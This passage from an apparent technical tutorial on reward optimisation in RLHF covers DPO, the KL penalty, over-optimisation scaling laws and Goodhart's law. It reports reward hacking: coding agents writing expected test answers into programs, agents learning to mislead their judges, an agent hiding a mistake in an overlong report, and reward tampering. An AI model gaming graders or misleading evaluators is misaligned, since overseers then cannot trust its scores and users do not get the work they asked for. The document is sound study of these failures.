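$Z$ doesn't depend on the policy, so the objective is highest when the KL divergence is zero. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$, which is the normalised product of the reference probability and $e^{r/\beta}$. Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian updating, with the reference policy as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the same formula for whole trajectories.

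In the three-reply example with $\beta = 1$, reply A keeps its weight of 0.60, B gets $0.39 \times e^1 = 1.06$ and C gets $0.01 \times e^3 = 0.20$. The total is 1.86, so the probabilities are 32%, 57% and 11%. B adds 1 point 57% of the time and C subtracts 2 points 11% of the time, so the expected true value is 0.35.

| | A | B | C | Expected proxy score | KL divergence (nats) | Expected true value |
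|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 39% | 1% | 0.42 | 0 | 0.37 |
| β = 2 | 47% | 50% | 3% | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.43 |
| β = 1 | 32% | 57% | 11% | 0.89 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| β = 0.5 | 8% | 38% | 54% | 1.99 | 1.97 | −0.69 |

At the optimum for $\beta = 1$, C scores 3 but is 10.8 times as likely as before, so subtracting the penalty of $\ln 10.8 = 2.38$ leaves 0.62. B scores 1 and loses 0.38 for becoming more likely, while A scores 0 and gains 0.62 for becoming less likely. All three end up at 0.62, so shifting probability between them can't improve the objective.

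No value of $\beta$ takes the true value above 0.43, whereas best-of-6 reached 0.78 with the same reward model. Best-of-6 did better despite moving the policy further than training with $\beta = 1$ does (0.73 nats against 0.27). This is because it uses only the ranking of the scores and can make no reply more than six times as likely. The exponential depends on the size of the score, and at $\beta = 1$ it multiplies C's weight by 20. A policy with a small KL divergence can therefore still do harm if the reward model's worst errors are also its highest scores.

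The right $\beta$ also depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling every score has the same effect on the optimum as halving $\beta$. Since a reward model's scale partly reflects how consistently its labelers chose, a $\beta$ that worked with one reward model may be far too small for another. Adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt doesn't change the optimum, because the constant cancels in the normalisation.

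Developers sometimes weaken the penalty without changing $\beta$. *DeepSeekMath* describes an iterative version of GRPO in which each round takes the latest policy as its new reference policy. If the reward model stayed the same, two rounds with $\beta = 1$ would multiply the original probabilities by $e^r$ twice, which has the same effect as one round with $\beta = 0.5$. The example would go from 0.35 to −0.69, even though $\beta$ was 1 in each round. The paper's procedure also retrains the reward model on the agent's new outputs between rounds, so the reward model can correct its score for C. Some recent work omits the penalty, as *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) does for a maths agent whose answers are checked by a rule.

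The formula describes the ideal policy, which training should produce if the network can represent it and the algorithm finds it. Real runs, however, stop early and work from samples. Korbak and colleagues distinguish between choosing the wrong target policy and failing to reach the right one. In the three-reply example, the target is wrong, so a better algorithm would only produce the wrong policy more reliably.

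### Imitating the best samples

Developers can also use ordinary fine-tuning to make the agent imitate its own best-of-n replies, which builds the selection into the weights. Ahmadian and colleagues tested a version called RAFT and found that RLOO made better use of the same samples. With the group A, A, B and C, RAFT would train the agent only on C, whereas RLOO would also train it to avoid A. RAFT was also more sensitive to noise and to the strength of the KL penalty.

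Repeating the procedure compounds the selection. If the agent imitated best-of-4 perfectly in each round, it would match best-of-16 after the second round and best-of-64 after the third. In the three-reply example, the chance of C would rise from 4% after one round to 15% after two and 47% after three, while the average true value would fall from 0.75 to 0.55 to −0.42.

The samples can come from the original agent or the current one. *DeepSeekMath* compared the two sources, keeping only solutions with correct answers. They performed about equally early in training, while the agent still resembled the original, but samples from the current agent were clearly better later.

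### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, trains the policy on preference pairs without first training a separate reward model. It starts from the optimum above and solves it for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \ln Z(x).$$

Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible reply. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two replies' scores, and $Z(x)$ is the same for both, so it cancels. Putting this difference into the usual reward-model loss gives a loss for the policy:

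$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\ln\sigma\left(\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \beta\ln\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right).$$

The policy's implicit reward for a reply is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio of the reply's probability after training to its probability before. With $\beta = 1$, training makes B 1.46 times as likely as before and A 0.54 times as likely, so their implicit rewards are 0.38 and −0.62. The difference is 1, the same as the difference between the reward model's scores for B and A.

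Each pair of replies changes the policy most when the implicit reward ranks the rejected reply above the chosen one. Rafailov and colleagues also tried raising the probability of chosen replies and lowering that of rejected ones without this weighting. The resulting model wrote nonsense, including summaries made up almost entirely of the word "when".

### Does DPO remove the reward model?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) removes the separate reward model and the need to generate text during training, which saves a lot of memory and effort. It still uses the Bradley–Terry assumption and the preference labels. Rafailov and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, DPO's implicit reward can match any reward function, except for a constant for each prompt that comparisons can't determine. If labellers prefer long replies or are persuaded by confident mistakes, DPO learns these biases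 from the comparison pairs, as a reward model would. The policy can also over-optimise the implicit reward.

DPO gives up the ability to score replies that nobody compared. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a reference policy that picks evenly between two replies and never produces a third. The only label says that the first reply beats the second. Under the KL-penalised objective, the agent can never start producing the third reply, because its divergence from the reference policy would be infinite. But DPO's loss is at its minimum whenever the second reply has zero probability and the first has more than zero, so most of the probability could end up on the third.

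The same gap exists in the three-reply example. If the recorded pairs contain only A and B, a policy that produces A 3.2% of the time, B 5.7% and C the remaining 91% has the same DPO loss as one that produces them 32%, 57% and 11% of the time. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) explains that DPO enforces the KL constraint only at the ideal solution, not during training. It also cites a theorem that methods like DPO need data covering everything the policy might produce, whereas online reinforcement learning needs data covering only what the best policy produces. Still, a separate reward model isn't automatically safer, because it would have to extrapolate a score for C from pairs that don't include it, and in this example the extrapolated score is 3.

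Results on which method is better are mixed. Rafailov and colleagues found DPO at least as good as PPO with models of up to 6 billion parameters. Zeng and colleagues report a later comparison on conversations in which GPT-4, as judge, chose PPO's replies 42% of the time and DPO's 30%, with the rest tied. Ahmadian and colleagues found RLOO consistently better than DPO. Online methods have two advantages in these comparisons, an explicit reward model and fresh samples. The *DeepSeekMath* result suggests that fresh samples help a good deal on their own. Developers can also use fresh samples with DPO, by labelling new pairs from the current policy after each round.

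### Adding several signals together

Most agents have to meet more than one standard. Developers usually multiply the score for each standard by a weight and add the results, as they do with the criteria in a rubric.

Zeng and colleagues describe the rewards used in a reproduction of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Each solution received 1 if its formatting was correct and −1 otherwise. It also received 2 for a fully correct answer, −1.5 for an incorrect one and −2 for one that was missing or unreadable. The table applies GRPO to an invented group of four solutions, first with these rewards and then with the formatting reward tripled.

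| Answer | Format | Advantage with format worth ±1 | Advantage with format worth ±3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | +1.36 | +1.37 |
| Right | Wrong | +0.37 | −0.36 |
| Wrong | Right | −0.37 | +0.36 |
| Wrong | Wrong | −1.36 | −1.37 |

With the heavier formatting reward, training discourages a correct but untidy solution and encourages a tidy wrong one. The reward for a correct answer hasn't changed, but it now adds 1.01 to a solution's advantage instead of 1.74, because the heavier formatting reward has increased the standard deviation that GRPO divides by.

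RLOO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so a right answer would still be worth 3.5 points more than a wrong one. The signals interact in RLOO too, through the KL penalty. A larger formatting reward pulls the policy further from the reference policy, and raising $\beta$ to limit this drift also weakens the effect of the answer reward. A weight of 3 therefore has no fixed effect, and developers have to check the balance again whenever they add or change a signal.

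Omitting a quality from the reward also affects the agent's behaviour. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned only from rule-based rewards, tended to mix languages in its answers because nothing in its reward discouraged it. DeepSeek addressed this in later training stages that used example answers and preference data.

Gans gives a reason for choosing the weights carefully before training. In his model of prediction, the weights affect which distinctions a system learns, as well as how it acts on them. If training leaves the system unable to tell two cases apart, adjusting its outputs afterwards cannot restore the distinction.

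### Does the agent come to want the reward?

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argued that nothing in the training process makes an agent want a high score, though people often describe trained agents this way. His argument covers policy-gradient methods such as PPO and REINFORCE. He calls an agent a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers reward without doing the task to doing the task without reward. A coding agent of this kind would rather alter the record of its test results to get credit than write working code for no credit.

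In the update above, the score is only a number that multiplies a change in the weights. The agent doesn't read it, and after training there may be no reward model running. Turner suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater". That description is accurate, but an agent can still have a good idea of how its work will be scored without ever receiving the score. Language models are trained on text about graders and reinforcement learning, and a coding agent can often open the tests. Turner's definition also depends only on what the agent chooses, so an agent could meet it without representing reward in its network.

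The next premise is that an update strengthens whatever computations produced the high-scoring output. A reward for finishing a proof strengthens the habits that led to the proof, and those habits may have nothing to do with reward. But training consists of many updates, and together they favour any policy that tracks the score more closely. If the reward were the number of exclamation marks in a reply, an agent might well learn to plan for exclamation marks. It would then be pursuing what the score measures, though not the score itself.

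Turner's argument also relies on the fact that different aims can produce the same behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known example in which an agent was rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. It learned to run to the right, not to look for the coin. A high training score therefore doesn't show what the agent is aiming at, but this also means it can't rule out reward-seeking. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that several similar motives are at least about as plausible, so caring about the task and caring about reward aren't the only possibilities.

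The last step requires opportunity, because an agent comes to value reward for its own sake only if it acts on that motive during training and scores well by doing so. A commenter on Turner's follow-up essay argues that an agent in a professional training set-up would find it very hard to stumble on a way to seize control of the reward signal itself. Milder opportunities are common, though. Coding agents have learned to write the expected test answers directly into their programs, and many people took this as proof that Turner was wrong.

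The follow-up, *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, replies that these agents found unintended solutions to their tasks, which is different from seeking reward for its own sake. The distinction is sound but offers limited reassurance, because an agent trying to work out what the tests will accept is no longer trying to meet the user's needs. Højmark and colleagues also found that later versions of one model sided more often with what they believed their grader wanted.

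Together, the premises support the claim that reward need not become an agent's goal, but not Turner's stronger claim that agents trained this way will not come to value reward above all else. Whether they do depends on what they know about their grader and which opportunities they encounter in training, and researchers have to find out by experiment.

The argument also doesn't cover systems that use a score while they act. A game-playing program that searches for the moves with the highest predicted reward is optimising that prediction. Best-of-n also optimises the score, because its selection step picks the highest-scoring output, even though the agent producing the outputs may not be aiming for a high score. *Two notions of a goal* describes another limit of the argument. An agent whose training has ended can only choose actions in pursuit of the aims it already has, but if an agent keeps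 learning after deployment, rewards go on changing its aims while it acts on them.

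## Over-optimisation: definition and measurements

Over-optimisation means continuing to optimise a proxy reward after further increases in it stop improving true quality, on average over the prompts the agent has to handle. In the three-reply example, the true value of the reply returned by best-of-n rose until n = 6 and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

Suppose one more step of optimisation raises the average proxy score by $\Delta P$ and changes average true quality by $\Delta R$, with both on the same scale. If $\Delta R$ is positive but smaller than $\Delta P$, there is a shortfall. If $\Delta R$ is zero, quality has reached a plateau, and if it is negative, quality is in decline. A shortfall alone is not over-optimisation, because stopping there would give up real improvement. In the example, going from one candidate to six is well worthwhile, even though it raises the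 proxy score by 0.65 and the true value by only 0.41.

Researchers disagree about whether a plateau counts as over-optimisation. Aouad and colleagues reserve the term for a strict decline, while Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, include plateaus. The wider usage makes practical sense because optimising beyond a plateau uses computing power and changes the agent without improving it. In one training run in *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026), for example, the gold reward peaked at step 370 and then stayed flat while the proxy reward kept rising.

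An over-optimised agent can still be better than it was before optimisation. In the example, best-of-12 has an expected true value of 0.66, which is worse than best-of-6 (0.78) but much better than a single reply (0.37).

### Overfitting, reward hacking and tampering

A model that overfits does better on its training examples and worse on new ones, by the same measure. As Lambert explains in *Lecture 9* of his course on RLHF, an over-optimised agent gets better at earning the proxy reward, even on new prompts, but the proxy is the wrong measure. Developers can tell the two apart by scoring the agent on new prompts. If the reward model's scores drop there, the agent has overfitted. If they stay high but people like the outputs less, the agent is over-optimised, and training on more prompts won't fix it.

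The reward model can also overfit the comparisons it was trained on, and the agent can exploit the errors that result. Lambert describes how Anthropic tested for this by splitting its preference data in half and training a reward model with 52 billion parameters on each half. The company then optimised an agent against one reward model and scored it with both. If only the score it was optimised against keeps rising, the agent is exploiting errors specific to that reward model's half of the data. The test would not detect a mistake that labelers made throughout the data, because both reward models would have learned it.

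Over-optimisation is a pattern in averages, whereas reward hacking is a behaviour, such as padding an answer because the reward model gives longer answers higher scores. An agent can hack its reward on a few prompts while its average quality is still rising. The terms are used loosely, though, and *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists over-optimisation among the synonyms and close relatives of reward hacking.

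Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. They call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. This condition is extremely strict. If the agent can adopt any mixture of behaviours, it holds only when one of the two rewards is constant or, as *Correlated Proxies* (2024) puts it, when the proxy is equivalent to the true reward up to scaling.

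A proxy can rank every output correctly and still be hackable, meaning that a change in the agent's behaviour can raise the average proxy score while lowering the average true value. Suppose three replies have true values of 0, 2 and 3 and proxy scores of 0, 1 and 3. An agent that always gives the middle reply has an average proxy score of 1 and an average true value of 2. An agent that chooses between the worst and best replies by flipping a coin averages 1.5 on both, so moving from the first agent to the second raises the proxy score and lowers the true value. This decline is possible but not inevitable, because an agent that fully optimised this proxy would give the best reply every time.

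*Correlated Proxies* adds that a definition of reward hacking should require the proxy to be reasonable before it is optimised. Optimising the true reward with its sign reversed would make things worse, but this would not be reward hacking because the reversed score was never a good proxy.

Reward tampering is also distinct from over-optimisation. Leike and colleagues divided reward hacking into reward gaming, where the agent exploits a flaw in the reward function, and reward tampering, where it interferes with the process that computes the reward. A better reward model could in principle prevent gaming, but a tampering agent bypasses or changes the reward model. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) covers agents that alter the reward program or its output, as well as agents that influence the feedback used to train it. Over-optimisation can happen without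 any tampering, even when the agent only writes text and the reward model never changes.

### Measuring the rise and fall

Gao and colleagues tested how far an agent can be optimised before it gets worse. They used the reward model from InstructGPT as their gold model to label 100,000 pairs of outputs, always marking the output with the higher gold score as better. They kept 10% of the pairs for testing and trained the smaller proxy models on the rest.

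They then optimised a GPT-3 agent, usually with 1.2 billion parameters, against each proxy. They used best-of-n and, separately, PPO, with no KL penalty in most runs. Afterwards they shifted all the scores so that the starting agent averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to have a standard deviation of 1.

The gold score rose and then fell under both methods. To describe the curves, the researchers used the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one:

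$$d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}.$$

The square root makes $d$ behave like a distance for small changes. Moving an even split between two replies to 60–40 gives a divergence of 0.020 nats. Moving it twice as far, to 70–30, gives 0.082 nats, about four times as much, but $d$ only about doubles, from 0.14 to 0.29.

The average gold score followed one formula for best-of-n and another for reinforcement learning:

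$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\, d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \ln d).$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the results, with different values for each method and reward model. This $\beta$ is not the strength of the KL penalty, which has the same symbol. Roughly, $\alpha$ describes how quickly the gold score rises with distance, and $\beta$ describes how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it.

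The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, which gives

$$d^* = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R_{\text{bon}}(d^*) = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}.$$

(A caption in the paper calls $\alpha/2\beta$ the maximum gold score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) For reinforcement learning, the slope is $\alpha - \beta \ln d - \beta$, so

$$d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d^*) = \beta\, d^*.$$

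With invented constants of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the best-of-n peak is at $d = 1/0.4 = 2.5$. The reinforcement learning peak, with invented constants of $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.2$, is at $d = e^{3-1} \approx 7.39$.

| Distance $d$ | KL divergence (nats) | Gold score, best-of-n | Gold score, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 2.5 | 6.25 | **1.25** | 1.04 |
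| 3.16 | 10 | 1.16 | 1.17 |
| 7.39 | 54.6 | | **1.48** |
| 20.1 | 403 | | 0 |

Best-of-n reaches its peak here with about 1,400 candidates. Even with 60,000, it would lose only a small part of the gain, and the gold score would return to zero only at about 200 billion candidates. Reinforcement learning has no such practical limit, because a developer can keep training. Under the same law, the gain falls to zero at $e$ times the peak distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak.

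The formulas summarise data and don't follow from a theory. The one for reinforcement learning is probably wrong very close to the starting policy, where its slope becomes infinite. Gao and colleagues tried replacing $\ln d$ with $\ln(1+d)$, which avoids the infinite slope, but the new formula predicted results at larger distances substantially worse.

The best evidence for these laws is that the best-of-n formula predicted results the researchers had not yet seen. They settled on it after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and the gold scores still followed the curve when they extended the experiment to n = 60,000, or 10 nats. For reinforcement learning, they fitted the formula to the early part of their runs and checked it against the later part, which is a weaker test because they had already seen those results when they chose the formula. They never found a satisfactory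 formula for the proxy score, so a developer who knows only the proxy score cannot use these laws to work out the gold score.

### What moves the peak

Policies could be optimised further against larger reward models before the true score began to fall. For reinforcement learning, a single value of $\alpha$ fitted reward models of every size, while $\beta$ fell as they grew. The peak distance depends exponentially on the ratio of $\alpha$ to $\beta$, so a modest fall in $\beta$ can move the peak a long way. In the invented case, lowering $\beta$ from 0.2 to 0.15 moves the peak from 55 nats to 403 and roughly doubles its height, from 1.48 to 3.01.

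More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Repeating the same data helped much less than collecting more. Guessing gives a loss of $\ln 2$, or 0.693. One pass over 2,000 comparisons gave an average loss of 0.686, four passes over the same 2,000 gave 0.684, and one pass over 8,000 different ones gave 0.655.

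Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes of agent, with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. Both agents' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores, although the researchers had expected the larger agent to exploit the reward model sooner. The larger agent gained less from optimisation because it started from a higher gold score.

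Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the agent and to over-optimise it. Lambert puts the difference at about ten times. A KL limit of 10 nats, for example, could therefore be too loose for best-of-n and needlessly tight for reinforcement learning. The two methods looked much more alike at equal proxy scores, though reinforcement learning eventually reached a higher gold score.

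Developers use the KL penalty largely to prevent over-optimisation. Surprisingly, at any given KL divergence, runs with the penalty had a higher proxy score than runs without it, but no measurable improvement in the gold score. The penalty kept the policy from drifting as far, so it affected the gold score in the same way as stopping the run early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be particularly sensitive to the training settings. PPO's own limit on each update also slowed the drift, even in runs without the penalty.

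### The gold model is not a person

In practice, the labels would come from people, who can pick an output that only appears to be what they want. Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that it leaves out this source of error.

In their best-of-n runs, a proxy with 12 million parameters chose among answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" It picked "A sponge" from 10 candidates (gold score 0.48), a sentence about a tornado from 1,000 (−0.34) and a description of a pothole from 30,000 (0.55). The gold model scored the pothole higher than the correct answer. The gold score on this question rose, fell and then rose again as the number of candidates grew. The smooth curves appear only in averages over many questions.

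The gold model and the proxies were also all built on GPT-3, so they may have shared some errors. When the gold model and a proxy overrate the same output, both scores rise and the experiment doesn't detect the over-optimisation. Both limitations probably make over-optimisation look milder than it would if people judged the outputs. The researchers also said that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that the laws might not hold for agents that could.

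Most later experiments have the same weakness. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) notes that nearly all work before it relied on synthetic gold models, because human evaluation is expensive and too slow to follow a training run.

### The same curve without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has no separate reward model, so there is no proxy score for a second model to check. But Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues looked for over-optimisation by training Pythia language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, each with seven strengths of KL constraint. GPT-4 then judged how often each model's summaries were better than the ones in the dataset.

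With all three methods, quality again rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Models with a loose constraint did best after a quarter of the training data and then got worse. IPO, which aims for a fixed margin between the chosen and rejected replies, was less prone to this decline than the other two. Correcting for length did not prevent the decline, so the agents were not merely learning to write longer summaries.

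The reinforcement learning formula fitted these results well, with half the error of a curve quadratic in the KL divergence. But the best-of-n formula, which is quadratic in $d$, fitted about as well. The results therefore support the general shape more strongly than they support either formula.

Larger models over-optimised less here. The smallest started to deteriorate almost immediately, and the largest showed little or no decline under IPO. A DPO agent is its own implicit reward model, so making the agent larger also makes the reward model larger, and a larger reward model delays the peak. This result therefore need not conflict with the finding that the agent's size made little difference.

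### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no tidy rule for the amount of preference data. Aouad and colleagues propose one. In a simplified model where the quality of possible replies follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, they proved that no method can improve average quality by more than

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

$K$ is the KL divergence the agent may use, $M$ is the number of comparisons, and $p$ is the share of all possible replies that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. An agent allowed too little divergence can't use the information in the comparisons, while diverging further when there is too little data brings no more improvement and risks over-optimisation. The KL budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of $M$, so ten times as many comparisons would justify at most about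 2.3 more nats, or at most ten times as many candidates in best-of-n.

The researchers trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold score each could reach. For their smallest proxy, a linear fit in $\sqrt{\ln M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons, explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57.1% for $M$. On the $\sqrt{\ln M}$ fit, going from 600 to 10,600 comparisons raises the peak over 100 times as much as going from 290,000 to 300,000.

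However, a line in $\ln M$ explained 99.0%, so the evidence is strong that returns diminish steeply but weaker for the exact formula. The experiments also used only best-of-n and a reweighting of stored samples that imitates the ideal KL-penalised policy. Nobody has yet tested the rule on human preferences or on an agent whose weights change during training. The theory assumes that the comparisons are fixed in advance, whereas developers can collect new ones on the agent's latest outputs. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that over-optimisation shrank when this was done repeatedly, with the improvement levelling off after about three rounds.

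### Generative judges

Two groups have repeated the experiment with generative reward models, which give their verdicts as text. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, used creative writing as the task. They trained a gold model with 32 billion parameters on Reddit votes between pairs of stories, and it agreed with 79% of held-out votes. They then used its labels to train proxy judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Some judges were trained to name the better story directly, and others to write out their reasoning first. Each judge picked the better of two new stories from an agent, and the researchers trained the agent on these choices with DPO.

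The reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often at every size, but they usually trained worse agents. Agents trained by judges that answered directly reached the higher peak in seven of eight matched comparisons. After the peak, they lost an average of 60 points on the Elo scale, a rating system based on head-to-head wins, compared with 130 for agents trained by reasoning judges. A 130-point lead means winning about 68% of the time. One reasoning judge trained a better agent when it was 79.2% accurate than after further training had raised its accuracy to 82.3%.

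Larger judges helped, even when the judge was already larger than the agent. Among judges that answered directly, replacing a 4-billion-parameter judge with a 14-billion-parameter one raised the peak of a 4-billion-parameter agent from 1488 to 1719. The pattern was less regular among reasoning judges, and the 8-billion-parameter judge did slightly better than the 14-billion-parameter one. Loosening the KL constraint improved gold ratings over the range tested, but the recorded divergences stayed below 1 nat and had been smoothed, so the results don't give a new law in terms of $d$.

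Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) seem to have reached the opposite conclusion in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They trained agents with GRPO on general instructions. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that reasons before answering. With judges that didn't reason, most agents eventually earned the top proxy score of 9, while their gold scores peaked and then collapsed. Larger judges raised the peak and delayed the collapse, but neither they nor a KL penalty prevented it. With reasoning judges, the gold score kept rising.

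When the researchers read the outputs, they found that this rise came from agents learning to mislead the judges, including the gold judge, instead of doing what the user asked. The run would have looked successful from the gold score alone.

The two groups may disagree about whether judges should reason before answering because they used different kinds of gold model. Raychev and colleagues used one that answers directly, and judges that answer directly did best. Liu, Yu and colleagues used one that reasons, and the best judges had learned to copy its reasoning from examples. Reasoning judges trained without those examples led to the usual collapse, although they agreed with the gold model nearly as often. In both studies, the best judges worked in the same way as the gold model, so they may have shared its mistakes. Neither group tested this explanation directly, but Raychev and colleagues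 raise a similar possibility for their own results.

They also used a larger model from the same family to compare the best stories produced under each kind of judge. Those produced under the direct-answer judges won 42 of 80 comparisons, which is too close to an even split to be conclusive. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the highest-rated version of an agent trained with a direct-answer judge began with the same line.

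## Why an accurate reward model can still mislead

A reward model can do well on every test its developers run and still make an agent worse. The usual explanation has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The reward model is accurate on outputs like those in its training data.
2. Optimisation moves the agent towards outputs that were rare in that data.
3. Selecting for high scores also selects for errors that raise the score.
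4. True quality can therefore fall, even though the measured accuracy was high.

A traffic simulation in *Correlated Proxies* illustrates all four steps. A few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers, and the true goal is to keep everyone's commute short. The proxy is the average speed of all vehicles, which is reasonable because higher speeds go with shorter commutes in ordinary traffic. The agent that optimised it learned to block the highway's on-ramps. Cars already on the highway then moved freely and raised the average, while cars on the ramps stopped. Human drivers almost never sit on a ramp indefinitely, so ordinary traffic would not have exposed the flaw.

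### Accurate on average

A reward model's accuracy is an average, so it can be high even when the score for a rare reply is far off. In the three-reply example, the reward model is wrong only about the harmful reply C, which it scores 5 points too high. C makes up 1% of replies, so the average error is 0.05. If C were a hundred times rarer, the average error would be 0.0005 and the correlation between score and true value would be 0.99. The policy with the highest expected score would still return C every time, and its regret (how far it falls short of the best possible policy) would still be 3 points.

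If the average size of the error is $\varepsilon$, the score of an output with probability $p$ can be wrong by as much as $\varepsilon/p$. With an average error of 0.001, an output that turns up once in a million samples could be scored 1,000 points too high, and a test on 100,000 samples would miss that output about nine times out of ten. Low average error guarantees low regret only if that error is tiny compared with the probability of the rarest output, and any particular long reply is extremely improbable.

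The best reply to this argument is that developers could require a reward model's largest error to be small, not just its average error. If no score were ever wrong by more than 0.1, the top-scoring output could be at most 0.2 worse than the best one, however hard the agent optimised. But this condition is hard to meet. *Correlated Proxies* reports that in many realistic cases of reward hacking, the proxy is wrong by arbitrarily large amounts in some situations.

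### Towards the rare outputs

In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues describe how strong optimisation pushes a policy towards outputs that the evaluator's training data barely covered. Surface features that usually accompany quality can dominate the scores of these outputs.

But rare outputs can be good. An answer better than anything in the training data is also rare there, and an agent that never produced anything unusual could hardly improve. Mild optimisation also keeps outputs close to familiar ones, since best-of-4 makes no output more than four times as likely. How far the second premise holds therefore depends on how strongly the agent is optimised, and rare outputs do harm only if the reward model also scores them wrongly.

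When an agent acts over many steps, small changes can add up. In another simulation from *Correlated Proxies*, an agent gives insulin to patients with diabetes, and the proxy puts too much weight on the cost of the insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step looks almost the same as the reference policy when developers compare the two action by action, but it leaves the patients' glucose levels far outside the healthy range.

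### Goodhart's law

In its popular form, Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being reliable once people optimise it. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen. The table illustrates them with a reward model that favours long answers.

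| Type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The measure is the goal plus noise, and selection picks up both. | Longer answers are better on average, but the longest of 100 is probably also unusually wordy. |
| Extremal | Selection reaches values where the old relationship no longer holds. | Answers improve with length up to 300 words, and the agent writes 3,000. |
| Causal | Changing the measure directly doesn't change the goal. | Informative answers are long because they have more to say, and the agent adds padding. |
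| Adversarial | Another agent with its own goals exploits the measure. | An agent that wants to hide a mistake buries it in a report too long for the judge to check. |

Gao and colleagues also use answer length to illustrate the extremal and causal types. They mention that in other experiments their optimised agents wrote very long answers when people would have preferred short ones.

Manheim and Garrabrant divide the extremal type into two cases. The reward model may have learned too simple a rule, such as a straight line fitted to the start of a curve. Or the relationship may change beyond a certain point, and even a perfect fit to the familiar range would not reveal the change.

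The types often occur together, and an agent that pads its answers may show three of them at once. But they differ in how much damage they can do, and the regressional type is mild enough that we can calculate its effect exactly.

### How much of a high score is luck?

Suppose that an output's score is its true quality $X$ plus an independent error $Z$, and that both have normal distributions. Gao and colleagues give the expected true quality of an output with score $s$:

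$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X+Z=s] = \mathbb{E}[X] + \big(s - \mathbb{E}[X] - \mathbb{E}[Z]\big)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}.$$

The fraction is the slope of the best straight line for predicting quality from the score. It equals the covariance of quality and score, which is $\mathrm{Var}(X)$, divided by the variance of the score. With normal distributions, this line gives the exact average quality at each score.

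If the error's variance is a quarter of the quality's, the fraction is $1/1.25 = 0.8$. An output that scores 2 points above average is then 1.6 points better in true quality on average, and the other 0.4 points are error. The same fraction applies to best-of-n because it selects on scores alone. If selection raises the average score by 2 points, it raises average true quality by 1.6.

This supports the third premise, because high scores do contain errors in the output's favour. But these errors alone can't make quality fall. The fraction is positive whenever quality varies, so a higher score always means higher expected quality. Even if the error's variance were nine times that of quality, a 2-point gain in the score would still raise expected quality by 0.2.

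Gao and colleagues found that their gold scores rose and then fell, so they conclude that either the errors didn't have this simple form or another Goodhart effect was involved. They expect the extremal type was mainly responsible, as agents moved outside the reward model's training distribution.

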